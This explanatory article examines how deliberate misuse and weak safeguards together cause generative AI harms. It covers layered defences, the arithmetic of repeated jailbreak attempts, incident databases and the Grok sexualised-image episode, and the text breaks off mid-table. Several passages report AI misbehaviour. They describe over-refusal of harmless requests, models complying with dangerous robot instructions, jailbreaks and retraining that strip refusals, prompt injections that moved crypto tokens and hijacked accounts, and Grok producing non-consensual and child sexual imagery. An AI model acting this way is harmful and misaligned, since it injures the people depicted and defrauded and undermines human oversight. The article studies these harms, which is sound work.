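# How Misuse and Weak Safeguards Combine to Produce Generative AI Harms at Scale

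## How misuse and weak safeguards produce harm together

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio, video or code in response to a request. They learn patterns from very large collections of existing material and generate new material that follows those patterns. Most people use them for ordinary tasks such as drafting letters or writing software, but some use them to defraud strangers, make sexual images of people without their consent, or fill social media with invented news. Whether such an attempt causes harm depends on who makes it, what the system's developers did to prevent it, and where the output goes.

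Most generative products are built on a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that can support many different products. The Center for Research on Foundation Models at Stanford University introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) and warned that every model adapted from a foundation model inherits its defects. A homework helper and a companion chatbot from unrelated companies can therefore share a weakness if they run on the same model. The model is only part of what a customer uses. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, distinguish the model, which turns inputs into outputs, from the system built around it, which may add a chat window, content filters and other software. A company can put protections in the model, in the surrounding system,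 in both, or in neither.

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to do something that harms others. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice to someone who asked in good faith has malfunctioned rather than been misused. *Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 372 studies of harmful text and language models, makes a similar distinction between harmful text that models produce unintentionally and text that people extract by deliberate manipulation. Misuse does not always require manipulation, however, since a fraudster can get a polite, well-spelled email just by asking for one.

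A safeguard is any measure meant to stop harmful use. A safeguard gap exists where a model, or the product built on it, has no safeguard against a harmful use or has one that fails. Some gaps are oversights, but companies leave others open deliberately because the capability has legitimate uses they want to keep.

### One request, from user to audience

In a hypothetical case, a man has a photograph of a colleague, copied from her social media page, and wants to turn it into a nude picture of her. The picture would be a deepfake, a synthetic or altered recording or image that realistically shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. It would also be non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of an adult made or shared without that person's consent.

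He opens an image-editing app and uploads the photograph with his request. The app may screen the request or pass it straight to a model, which often belongs to another company. The model declines or produces the picture, and the app may check the picture before showing it to him. If he receives the picture, he saves it and posts it in a group chat or on a social platform, whose rules and moderators help determine how many people see it and for how long. Before he typed anything, an app store had listed the app, and a hosting site may have distributed the model to the app's developer.

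NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US government's standards agency, states that misuse risks "are not a function of the model alone" and gives nearly everyone on this path a role in preventing misuse. Hosting sites can set terms of service and watch for violations. App developers inherit the risks of the model they build on, and their own design decisions raise or lower those risks. Platforms that host no AI may still carry its output.

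It is hard to say how much each link in the chain contributes to the harm. The man's intention is necessary throughout, but if an app refuses his request, he may give up or try a different app. He could also have used ordinary photo-editing software, which is why NIST's draft counts only marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what existing tools already allow. A related term, uplift, means how much more an actor can do with AI than without it, in speed, scale or depth. The uplift here is large for someone with no editing skills, while a professional retoucher mostly saves time.

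### The layers of safeguards, and why each can fail

Developers expect any single safeguard to fail some of the time, so they layer several, a strategy known as defence-in-depth. The *International AI Safety Report*'s Second Key Update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the layers as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, where harm gets through only if the holes line up.

The lowest layer of defense is the training data. A model that has seen little of some kind of material is usually worse at producing it, so developers remove certain material before training starts. The datasets are far too large for people to read, and the automated tools that sort them make mistakes, partly because differences in language and cultural context make the task harder. Much of the material is also harmful only when misused. Images of nudity have lawful uses, but a generator trained on them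 can produce non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). According to the 2025 update, removing data seems to work better against complex abilities, such as helping to build weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. Writing a scam message is also a simple ability. Removing data can also cost developers business, because the coding skill that customers pay for is also useful for attacking computers.

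The next safeguard is training the model to refuse harmful requests. After the main training, developers have people rate the model's answers and train it further towards those that score well. They also write their own attacks and train the model to resist them, which is called adversarial training. Both methods adjust the model's parameters until it declines the examples, rather than giving it a rule such as "never help with fraud", so its response to a request unlike the examples depends on how well the learned pattern generalizes. The data that teaches the model its abilities is much larger and more varied than the data that teaches it to refuse, so it can answer well in many phrasings, languages and formats in which it has had little practice declining. Developers also need to know of a specific failure before they can train against it, which leaves them responding to attackers who have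 already found one.

The best-known weakness of safeguards is their sensitivity to phrasing. A jailbreak phrases or structures a request so that a model provides what its safeguards are meant to block. NIST describes trained refusals as brittle because models often comply once an adversary reframes the request or adds text to it.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested models on 200 harmful requests from a standard English test set and on translations of them into dozens of other languages. One open model, Olmo 3.1, gave no unsafe answers to the English originals but answered 13.7% of the translated versions unsafely. Other models differed, with Llama 3.3 doing worst in English and two others giving unsafe answers less than 1% of the time in nearly every comparison. One of those two, GPT-OSS-20B, also refused about 32% of harmless requests built on the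 same templates, though the true rate of needless refusal is probably lower because human reviewers accepted only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked. A model's safety in English is therefore a poor guide to its safety in other languages, and a model can have a low rate of unsafe answers across languages partly because it refuses harmless requests too.

Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) found an even larger effect of format in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*. They gave seven leading models five dangerous tasks, first as written requests and then as instructions to a simulated robot that the model controlled. The models refused 73% of the written requests and between 18% and 25% of the robot instructions, depending on the type of control. On a physical robot, six of the models refused 18% of 612 trials in which they directed the position of the robot's grippers. Some models working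 from camera images misidentified the objects, which explains part of the drop, but naming the objects for the models in the simulation did not raise the refusal rate. GPT-5.6 Sol refused in every written sample to stab a baby doll, but tried to stab it in every simulated trial where the objects were named. The test used only five tasks with one wording each, so the exact percentages don't mean much, but the size of the drop is harder to dismiss.

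Filters are separate programs that screen requests to a model and the model's outputs. They can catch what the model fails to refuse. Bengio and colleagues, in the 2026 report, rate them as very effective at reducing both accidental harm and misuse, though they need extra computing power and some attacks defeat them. Their basic limit is that they examine only words or pixels. The pixels of an image don't show whether the person in it consented, and a message asking an employee to pay an invoice can read exactly the same whether a manager or a thief sends it.

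In account enforcement, the provider monitors each person's requests over time and restricts or closes the accounts of people who keep attempting abuse, including abuse that no single request reveals. Some misuse is spread too thinly to detect, and a person who loses one account can often open another. Providers also sometimes penalise safety researchers, whose work resembles an attack. Account enforcement is impossible when a model runs on the user's own computer, because the provider cannot see the requests.

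The last layer in this sequence is platform moderation, the review and removal of what people post. It starts only after the material exists, often on a platform with no connection to the company whose model made it. Invisible watermarks and data attached to the file can help a platform recognise AI output, but people can remove or forge both. Moderators usually act after some people have seen the post, and they do not review telephone calls that use cloned voices.

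### Three routes to harm

People can misuse generative AI to harm others by using a capability that nobody restricted, bypassing a safeguard, or using a model whose safeguards someone has removed.

Unrestricted use is the least dramatic of these and needs the least skill. The person asks for something the product does for everybody, such as a fluent business email or a realistic narrator's voice, and then uses it to deceive. No safeguard malfunctions, because none covers the case. AI mainly changes the economics of this deception. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* that an attacker used to choose between sending one generic message to thousands of people and writing carefully to a few. A model can now tailor a message to each recipient at very low cost. The company could restrict this capability, but that would also restrict the marketers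 and charities who send tailored messages. How much blame falls on the product depends on whether the company could have used a narrower restriction and chose not to.

Evasion occurs when a request gets past an existing safeguard, whether through a jailbreak or simple persistence. The effort involved is usually good evidence of bad intent, but someone writing in a language other than English may get past a safeguard without knowing that the same request would have been refused in English. Responsibility is more evenly shared than with unrestricted use, because the user generally meant harm and the company recognised the danger but built a safeguard that failed.

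Removing safeguards is mostly a problem with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, and which nobody can recall. The download leaves out the provider's filters, account checks and usage logs, which run on the provider's servers. It includes the model's trained refusals, but further training can undo them. One skilled person can do this and share the altered model with thousands of people without that skill, who may then never face a safeguard. Hosting sites can delete such copies, but this deters casual users more than determined ones. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the training data can be ten times as effective at preventing harmful retraining as defences added after training, although the model may lose some useful abilities.

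A remedy for one route may do nothing for another. Doubling a chatbot company's spending on filters has no effect on a model with its safeguards removed that runs on somebody's laptop, and keeping model weights private does not prevent misuse of an email that any chatbot would write. People also move between routes. If a popular image app closes a gap, some of its abusers will give up and others will download an altered model, so the harm prevented depends on the proportion who give up. It is rarely possible to tell from an image which route someone used, since all three can produce the same picture.

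### Repeated tries and large volumes

A safeguard that rarely fails can still fail many times a day. The figures below are invented for illustration unless a source is named.

Suppose that each attempt to get a forbidden output succeeds with probability p. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

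1 − (1 − p)^n

If each try has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguard, a user has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, 63% in a hundred, and 95% in three hundred. If the company improves the safeguard tenfold, so that each try has a 0.1% chance, a hundred tries give only about a 10% chance, but a thousand bring it back to 63%. The user needs about ten times as many tries for the same chance of success, which may discourage someone typing prompts by hand but is much less of an obstacle to someone who has automated the process.

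Bengio and colleagues reported in the 2025 update that skilled attackers with ten attempts got past the safeguards of leading models about half the time. If those attempts had been independent, each would have had only about a 7% chance of success. A test that allowed only one attempt per attacker would have made the same models look much safer.

In practice, p differs from one request to the next. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give each request its own probability p_i of producing the unwanted output, so that the chance of at least one bad output across n requests becomes

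1 − ∏(1 − p_i)

where ∏ stands for multiplying the terms for all n requests together. For a given average, uneven odds make success across a varied set more likely. Imagine a hundred different requests of which one always works and the other ninety-nine never do. The average is still 1%, but someone who tries all hundred is certain to succeed. Someone who picks one at random and repeats it a hundred times has a 1% chance. Variety pays, and repetition pays only when the request had some chance to begin with. Jones and colleagues found that many do: requests that a model nearly always refuses will sometimes, on repeated sampling, draw a useful answer.

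Testing before release can miss rare dangerous requests. A typical test set contains hundreds or thousands of requests, while deployed models handle billions a day, so a one-in-a-million request will probably come up in use but not in the test. Jones and colleagues tried to estimate this risk by extrapolation. They measured how likely each request in a small set was to produce harmful output, fitted a line to the ten most dangerous (after a logarithmic transformation), and extended it to predict the worst case in larger sets. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst case among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the actual value, which is useful as a warning but still a wide margin.

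Volume has the same effect even if nobody tries twice. If a product receives 100 million requests a day and 1 in 10,000 is abusive, it receives 10,000 abusive requests a day. Safeguards that stop 99% of them still let 100 through each day, or 36,500 a year. The company can tighten its filters, but this will usually block more harmless requests from paying customers. If the filters already block one harmless request in a thousand by mistake, they wrongly block about 100,000 a day, roughly ten for every abusive request they stop.

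Stacking safeguards helps a great deal if they fail independently. Three safeguards that each miss one abusive request in ten would together miss one in a thousand. If every request that gets past the model's refusals also gets past the filter, the filter adds nothing, and the three together miss one in a hundred, even if the third still fails independently.

These calculations leave out several things, including users' learning between tries, which raises their chances, and account bans, which lower them. Someone who sees which version of a request came closest will start the next attempt from there, so p rises as they go and the formula understates their chances. The misuse forecasts by Jones and colleagues have the same limit because they assume that users do not adapt. Bans reduce n. If the provider closes an account after five blocked attempts, a 1% chance per try gives that account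 a total chance of about 5%. Twenty accounts restore the original hundred tries, so the value of a ban depends heavily on how hard it is to open a new account.

The calculations also treat every output as equally harmful, though harm often depends on the audience. A fabricated news story that nobody opens does little damage, so for such material the platform that spreads it may matter more than the model that wrote it. Audience size is a weaker guide to the harm of NCII, since a picture seen by six colleagues can do more harm to the woman in it than one seen by thousands of strangers. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM), a term that includes material made or altered with AI, harms children however few people see it, and moderating it afterwards does not make its creation harmless.

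## What records of reported incidents show

Finding out what has happened requires records of real incidents, because invented figures can only show how misuse could get past a safeguard. An incident is a reported event, logged in a public database, in which an AI system contributed to harm. Researchers mostly use three such databases. The AI Incident Database (AIID) takes submissions from contributors, which human editors review. The AIAAIC repository also relies on manual review and covers controversies as well as incidents. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which uses language models to sort a commercial news feed.

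Two research teams, one at Google and one at Carnegie Mellon University, have read hundreds of public reports by hand to tally the ways generative AI harm arises. Both found that many more people misused ordinary features than bypassed safeguards.

### Google's count of misuse tactics

Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Misuse*, collected 191 cases from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. They found the reports through keyword searches and a tool that scans social media and news sites. Two authors read each report separately, noted the tactics involved, and settled disagreements by discussion. Generative tools have since improved so much that the study is mainly a history of their first year or so of mass use.

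The team distinguished exploiting a system's capabilities from compromising the system. Using a voice generator to fake a politician's voice exploits a capability, because the tool is made to produce voices, while jailbreaking a chatbot or tampering with its training data compromises the system. The team listed ten tactics that exploit capabilities. The counts below are totals from its breakdown of tactics by goal.

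| Tactic | What the person does | Example | Times recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Acts as a real person | Robocalls in a fake Joe Biden voice, apparently meant to suppress votes in New Hampshire | 55 |
| Scaling and amplification | Automates or multiplies output | Researchers mass-emailing US state legislators with GPT-3 | 34 |
| Sockpuppeting | Invents online personas | Fake accounts defending the United Arab Emirates' presidency of a climate summit | 31 |
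| Falsification | Fabricates evidence, events or documents | AI images shared in connection with the Israel-Hamas conflict | 29 |
| NCII | Makes sexual images of an adult without consent | Celebrities inserted into explicit images | 22 |
| Appropriated likeness | Alters or reuses a person's features | Photographs of detained Indian wrestlers, changed to show them smiling | 20 |
| Intellectual property infringement | Uses someone's work without permission | A ChatGPT replica of a specialist book, on sale at Amazon | 11 |
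| CSAM | Makes sexual material depicting children | Deepfake material on sale on a shopping site | 9 |
| Targeting and personalisation | Tailors an attack to its recipient | Phishing emails written with a chatbot called WormGPT | 5 |
| Counterfeit | Passes off an imitation as the original | Fraudulent copies of ChatGPT and Google's Bard | 3 |

Marchal and colleagues report that nearly nine in ten cases exploited generative AI's capabilities. A case could involve several tactics, and they recorded 249 uses of tactics, of which 219 (88%) were exploitation. Of the same 249 uses, 27% were meant to manipulate opinion, 21% to make money, 18% to commit fraud and 6% to harass. Another 15% were for research, mostly by people testing systems for weaknesses.

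These goals describe what the maker wanted, which can hide what happened to the victim. Of the 22 uses of NCII, the team filed 11 under profit and only 8 under harassment, because many makers were selling the images or charging for "undressing" services. The 6% for harassment therefore leaves out much of the sexual abuse in the data.

The team recorded 30 uses of tactics that compromise a system, and 28 were research. The two real-world compromises were Nightshade, a tool that lets artists invisibly alter their pictures to damage any model trained on them, and FreedomGPT, a chatbot offering uncensored answers. All four recorded jailbreaks were research. Marchal and colleagues caution that jailbreaks may be happening without publicity, so the true number of real attacks could be higher.

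Many of the cases broke no rule. Consultants hired by a Philadelphia sheriff's team used AI to invent favourable news stories for her campaign website, and small businesses filled online shops with low-quality AI-written books. But the exploitation group also includes non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which the researchers note that providers generally prohibit regardless of how the maker uses them. Any product that generates such material therefore has a safeguard gap, but the researchers classify the tactic the same way whether the safeguard was missing or failed.

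### Carnegie Mellon's count of failures

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) examined more directly what had gone wrong in 499 generative AI incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC. They left out the OECD's monitor because software compiles it and its definition of an incident is broader. Two of them coded each incident for the kind of output, the people harmed, up to two harms, and every "sociotechnical failure mode" that applied. They define a failure mode as a way in which a system, its makers, its users or the institutions around it harm someone or put them at risk. They identified 41 types of harm and 14 failure modes.

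| Stage | Failure mode | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Problematic collection and use of data | 86 |
| | Poor-quality training data | 25 |
| | Resource demands | 3 |
| Development and evaluation | Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 56 |
| | Failure to comply with contextual norms | 36 |
| | Lack of robustness against adversarial prompting | 19 |
| | Failure of safety guardrails | 13 |
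| | Failure of commonsense reasoning | 2 |
| Release | Unanticipated use | 6 |
| | Lack of transparency about abilities and limits | 3 |
| Use | Malicious use | 198 |
| | Undisclosed or unwelcome use | 80 |
| | Improper use, such as unchecked professional work | 23 |
| | Contested use, where nobody is sure AI was involved | 7 |

Malicious use appears in 40% of the incidents. Weakness to adversarial prompting, which includes jailbreaks, appears in 4%, and failed guardrails in 3%. At most 32 incidents were coded with either of these last two failures. Malicious use was the most common failure for images, audio and video, while hallucination was common in systems that produce text.

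Most of the harm fell on people who had never used the system. The most common harm was impersonation or identity theft (108 incidents), followed by political manipulation (95). Li and colleagues contrast these findings with an analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, in which most of the harm fell on users and most of it was not malicious. They attribute the difference to generative AI itself. This difference matters for safeguards because a company hears from its customers when a product fails them, but the subject of a deepfake is usually not a customer. Li and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to protect such people unless an outside body rewards or requires it.

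The coders also found that failures often occur together. In several incidents, a lawyer filed a document citing court cases that a chatbot had made up. They recorded both a hallucination by the model and improper use by the lawyer, who had not checked the citations. Preventing either failure would have prevented the harm.

However, the coders seldom recorded such combinations. The counts in the table add up to 557 codes across 499 incidents, so if every incident received at least one code, no more than 58 (about 12%) received two or more. More of these harms probably had several causes, but the public reports rarely contained enough detail to identify more than one. The coding scheme may have contributed too, since coders had to identify the issue that "most proximally contributed to the harm", which in a case of deliberate abuse is nearly always the abuse itself.

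### Do broken safeguards matter little?

The 13 failed guardrails recorded in 499 incidents are weak evidence that safeguards are a minor part of the problem, partly because coders could record a failure only if somebody had reported it. A journalist covering a voice-cloning scam can establish that a family lost money, but can rarely find out which product made the voice, what the scammer typed, or whether the product refused at first. The company may know, but Li and colleagues point out that companies have little incentive, and often no duty, to publish problems with their guardrails.

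A safeguard that never existed is even harder to record. Li and colleagues define a guardrail failure as a safety feature that breaks down or causes a new problem, so the definition doesn't cover a product that never had the feature. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe an example in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, their study of 1,331 incidents involving children. In 2023, students in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial app to make fake nude images of their classmates. The researchers coded the case as malicious use. They noted as a contributing factor that the tool had no restriction on depicting identifiable minors, but their method allowed only one primary failure per incident, so their totals don't include the missing restriction.

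Databases also leave out the attempts that safeguards stop. Suppose, with invented figures, that two image apps each receive 1,000 abusive requests. One app has a safeguard that blocks 95% of them, so it produces 50 harmful images. The other has no safeguard and produces 1,000. If every image becomes an incident and the coders have perfect information, they will find a failed safeguard in 50 of 1,050 incidents, or just under 5%. Giving the second app the same safeguard would have prevented 950 incidents, or about 90%, provided that the blocked users did not go elsewhere. Failed safeguards can therefore account for a low share of incidents when safeguards work very well and products without them cause a great deal of harm.

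In every incident where Li and colleagues could identify the nudification tool, it was built on an open-source model such as Stable Diffusion. They conjecture that most of the worst applications are also built on open-source models, but acknowledge that public reports seldom make clear whether a model was open or closed.

Much of the reported misuse took little technical skill, and some of it involved output that no provider prohibited. Better jailbreak resistance would not have prevented the sheriff's invented news stories. Marchal and colleagues recommend countering this kind of deception with measures aimed at the audience, such as prebunking, which means showing people manipulation techniques before they encounter them.

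### Media bias, worst cases and missing denominators

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the process by which harms reach a database as a funnel. Someone must first notice the harm, and a woman who never learns that a fake picture of her exists cannot report it. Someone must also recognise that AI played a part, make a record and pass it to somebody who reports it. The database's editors or software must then find the report and accept it as within scope. Databases tend to include sudden, dramatic harm to English-speaking victims who speak up, and to miss slow or diffuse harm to people far from the international press.

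Databases can influence the press in turn. In February 2026, *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), a blog post on 108 new AIID entries, called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian ran a headline about industrial-scale deepfake fraud and attributed the finding to a study. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts the episode as a sign of how much the public wants such judgements and how carefully researchers need to make them.

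Some harms coded in incident records may not have happened. When a report did not make clear whether anyone had suffered, Li and colleagues coded the worst case they could imagine. For example, when a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, the coders assumed that the decision was wrong and that the user suffered significantly from it. This method keeps near misses in the data, but the resulting counts combine actual and possible harms. Such judgements are also hard to make consistently. Jiao and colleagues flagged possible worst cases separately, and two coders agreed only moderately on the flags (a Cohen's kappa of 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

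The most serious limitation is the missing denominator. A database gives the number of reported harms, which depends on three quantities:

N = E × h × r

Here E is the amount of use, h is the rate of harm per use, and r is the probability that a harm reaches the database. If the incident count N doubles, people may be using the technology twice as much, each use may be causing twice as much harm, or each harm may be twice as likely to be recorded. The count alone is not enough to tell which.

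Mengesha and colleagues compared reported incidents with estimated totals for chatbots' inadequate responses to people in the US who are thinking about suicide or self-harm. These responses are malfunctions rather than misuse, but the counting problem is the same. Matching AIID entries rose sixfold, from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. Using usage surveys and figures published by OpenAI, they estimated that conversations with inadequate responses rose much less, from about 2.4 million to 4 million. Relevant conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share with inadequate responses fell from 60% to about a third. The estimates are rough because they assume that other companies' chatbots perform like ChatGPT.

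Duplicate entries also inflate the counts. The OECD's monitor groups articles published within four days of one another, so later coverage of the same event can become a new entry. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for the same problem and found 77 matches for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the trend, three individual cases remained.

Abraham and colleagues tested press-based records against official ones. California requires companies testing driverless cars to report every collision within ten days, and the researchers compared those reports with AIID entries from January 2019 to February 2025. The monthly counts were only weakly correlated, at 0.123 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers also assigned each month a phase, such as "rapid expansion", based on each source. The two sources agreed on 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected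 by chance. Some mismatch was inevitable because newspapers ignore many of the minor collisions that companies must report. The test also covered driverless cars, not generative AI. It cannot be repeated for deepfakes because there are no comparable official figures.

Deliberate harm is especially hard to measure per attempt, because attackers do not announce their attempts and failed attacks go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues could not tell whether deepfake scams or AI-assisted cyberattacks were becoming more or less harmful per attempt, and they could classify voice-clone fraud only by using a weak proxy for the number of people targeted. For harms as common as sexual deepfakes, they recommend surveys and platform data instead of incident reports. Legal reporting duties offer limited help for now. As of May 2026, the European Union's rules applied to high-risk systems and the most powerful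 general-purpose models but did not require the reports to be published. California's rules applied to a handful of developers and only to extreme events.

### Incidents since 2025

The number of reported AI incidents has kept rising. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, gives 149 incidents for 2023, 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that the OECD monitor's monthly figures rose overall up to August 2026 and that misuse and crime grew rapidly. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, so part of the increase may reflect growing coverage of AI.

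Abraham and colleagues tried to correct for this in a separate analysis of 296 deepfake incidents. They adjusted the monthly counts for public attention, measured by Google searches, and for the availability of deepfake software, measured by the popularity of eight projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The adjusted figures rose in March 2022 and stayed high until the data ended in September 2025, whereas the raw counts did not surge until 2023. Developers' interest in eight projects is a poor guide to how many people use a commercial voice cloner or a nudify website, so the March 2022 date is less certain than it looks. The team also found that risk fell after TikTok introduced a policy in August 2020, but found no such benefit from later international declarations and laws. That would support acting through the platforms that distribute deepfakes, but the estimate rests on very few cases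 because almost no incidents were recorded in 2020.

Misuse is still the largest category in most counts of incidents by type. Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, classified 133 AIID incidents reported between May and November 2025 and put 61% under misuse and 27% under unreliable outputs. His misuse category combines jailbreaks with ordinary deepfakes, so it doesn't show how often safeguards were broken rather than absent. He writes elsewhere in the paper that unreliable outputs and biases were the most prevalent failures, which contradicts his counts. *Seeking Human Security Consensus* (2026), which draws on 1,126 generative AI incidents, lists the dominant types as disinformation and hallucination, impersonation and fraud, and damage to reputation. The first type combines deliberate disinformation with model errors,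 so the share of incidents that involve misuse is unclear.

Incident counts in the AIID can depend heavily on where people look. The *AI Incident Roundup* for May to July (Atherton, 2026) sorts 148 new entries into themes, including 27 on scams and impersonation, 25 on political influence and 12 on sexual imagery. Atherton warns that these counts do not measure how often each harm occurs. He searched Kosovo's local press for incidents that foreign media had missed, and 14 of the 25 influence entries concern Kosovo. Without those 14, scam entries would outnumber influence entries by 27 to 11.

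The large study of children's incidents departs from the pattern. Jiao and colleagues coded malicious use as the main failure in 228 of 1,331 incidents (17%), compared with 398 (30%) in which a system violated the norms of its setting. In one such violation, a Snapchat chatbot discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Their data include recommendation algorithms and a school weapons detector, which partly explains the lower share of malicious use. Their codebook also let coders record that a product lacked protections its users needed. The boundaries between the codes are uncertain, though. Coders' agreement on failure modes was 0.67, and researchers usually want at least 0.80 on that measure before drawing firm conclusions. Coders had particular trouble telling malicious use from merely improper use.

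Attacks on AI systems themselves now happen outside research. Atherton's list includes three reported incidents from May 2026. In one, someone used a message in Morse code to make a trading bot linked to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, transfer $200,000 in cryptocurrency tokens. In another, a petition to a Brazilian labour court contained hidden instructions meant to manipulate an AI system called Galileu. In the third, attackers used Meta's AI support bot to take over high-profile Instagram accounts. Marchal and colleagues had found only two real-world compromises in 15 months, neither of them a theft. The change is likely due in part to AI agents, which act on a user's behalf through other software. They can now move money and change account settings, so attackers have more to gain from tricking them.

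*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) has begun to catalogue such events, with 487 records from 2022 to 2026. In 336 of these a generative system took an action, and 81 of those (24%) involved actual harm. Kumar, HN and colleagues warn against treating 24% as the risk of using an agent, because many of the other 255 records are demonstrations by researchers or responsibly disclosed weaknesses. They also rule out using the registry to estimate how often agents fail or how well protective controls work.

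## Grok's image editing on X, December 2025 to January 2026

Incident databases count an event once, whether it involves one picture or several million. An event near the upper end of that range took place around New Year 2026 on X, formerly Twitter. Grok, xAI's chatbot, has a public account on X, and users could ask it to alter a photograph of a real person. Grok would then post the result publicly. xAI also owned X, so one company controlled the model, the product built on it and the platform that published the output.

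### From launch to restriction

xAI had already given Grok a "Spicy Mode" in August 2025, which TechSpot describes as designed for sexual and other adult output. On 29 December, according to The Independent, X presented users with a feature for altering real photographs. It required no editing skill. AFP, in *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026), gives "put her in a bikini" and "remove her clothes" as typical requests.

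The surge began on 31 December, two days after the editing feature launched. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reconstructed it for the New York Times in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. That day, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body superimposed on it. Grok had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days. It posted more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many, in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January. Because the feature was so new, these figures don't show how much of the increase Musk caused.

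The people in the pictures included actresses, musicians, influencers and women who appeared to be ordinary users of the platform. Indicator reports that Grok also put a bikini on the corpse of a woman whom an immigration agent had killed in Minneapolis, and accepted a request to add a swastika bikini to a photograph of a Holocaust survivor. On 6 January, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that four days of heavy traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history, but did not mention the images.

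X first limited image creation by the Grok account to paying users, on 8 January according to Conger and colleagues and 9 January according to most other outlets. The number of images fell sharply, but Futurism noted that subscribers could still use Grok to undress people in images and that Grok's web version still offered this for free. On 14 January, X added further blocks and said that nobody could now prompt the Grok account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis.

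The second restriction had an effect on X but very little elsewhere. Over the following week, the Grok account mostly ignored requests for bikinis, though it still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Grok's separate app and website continued to make sexual content in private. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove CSAM, had found that people were using the app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator. Apple and Google kept the app in their stores. Engadget points out in *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* that both companies prohibit such apps and had removed similar ones from other developers.

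In June 2026, IBTimes UK reported that explicit material was still on the Grok platform (*Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*), though this could have been old pictures that had not been removed. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people when users stated that the subjects had not consented, which is more direct evidence about the safeguards. The News International cited this finding in October in *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), but did not say when Reuters had made the requests.

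### How many images

The best-known figure, about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse. Musk sued the group in 2023 over its research on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending when the Grok figures appeared.

The CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok posted publicly between 29 December and 8 January, and used an AI tool to help sort them. An image counted as sexualised if it was photorealistic and showed a person in a sexual position or situation, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids. The sample contained 12,995 sexualised images (65%), including 101 of people who were probably children, according to the CCDH counts reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions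 of sexualized images*.

The estimated total in each category is

k × N / n

where k is the number of matching images in the sample, n is the sample size of 20,000, and N is the number of images Grok posted, about 4.62 million before rounding. Each sampled image therefore stands for about 231 posted ones. The 12,995 sexualised images become 3,002,712, and the 101 images of children become 23,338.

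A different random sample would have given somewhat different counts. If p is the share of matching images, k/n, its standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

and a range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of p will contain the true share in about 95% of samples. For the images of children, p is 0.505% and the standard error is 0.050 percentage points. The range runs from about 0.41% to 0.60% of all images, or roughly 19,000 to 28,000 images. The same calculation puts the total for all sexualised images at 3 million, give or take about 31,000. Sampling luck could thus shift the estimate for children by a fifth, but the overall total by only 1%.

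The formula doesn't account for sorting mistakes, which could matter more. If, hypothetically, the method had wrongly labelled one in every thousand of the other sampled images as a sexualised child, about 20 of the 101 images would be errors and the estimate would fall to around 18,700. Correcting for children mistaken for adults would raise the estimate.

Later accounts have presented the number as more certain than it is. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least" 23,000 CSAM images, but 23,000 is the middle of a range. The CCDH's definition also includes images of children in ordinary swimwear, which may or may not legally be CSAM, depending on the image and the country.

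Conger and colleagues used a different method and reached a lower total. They ran 525,000 of Grok's images through two AI models, one to find images containing women and one to judge whether those images were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised images of women. Bouchaud had earlier collected about 20,000 Grok images for the research group AI Forensics, and his report, *Grok Unleashed*, covers a period that ended just as the surge began.

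| Estimate | Images dated | Images examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
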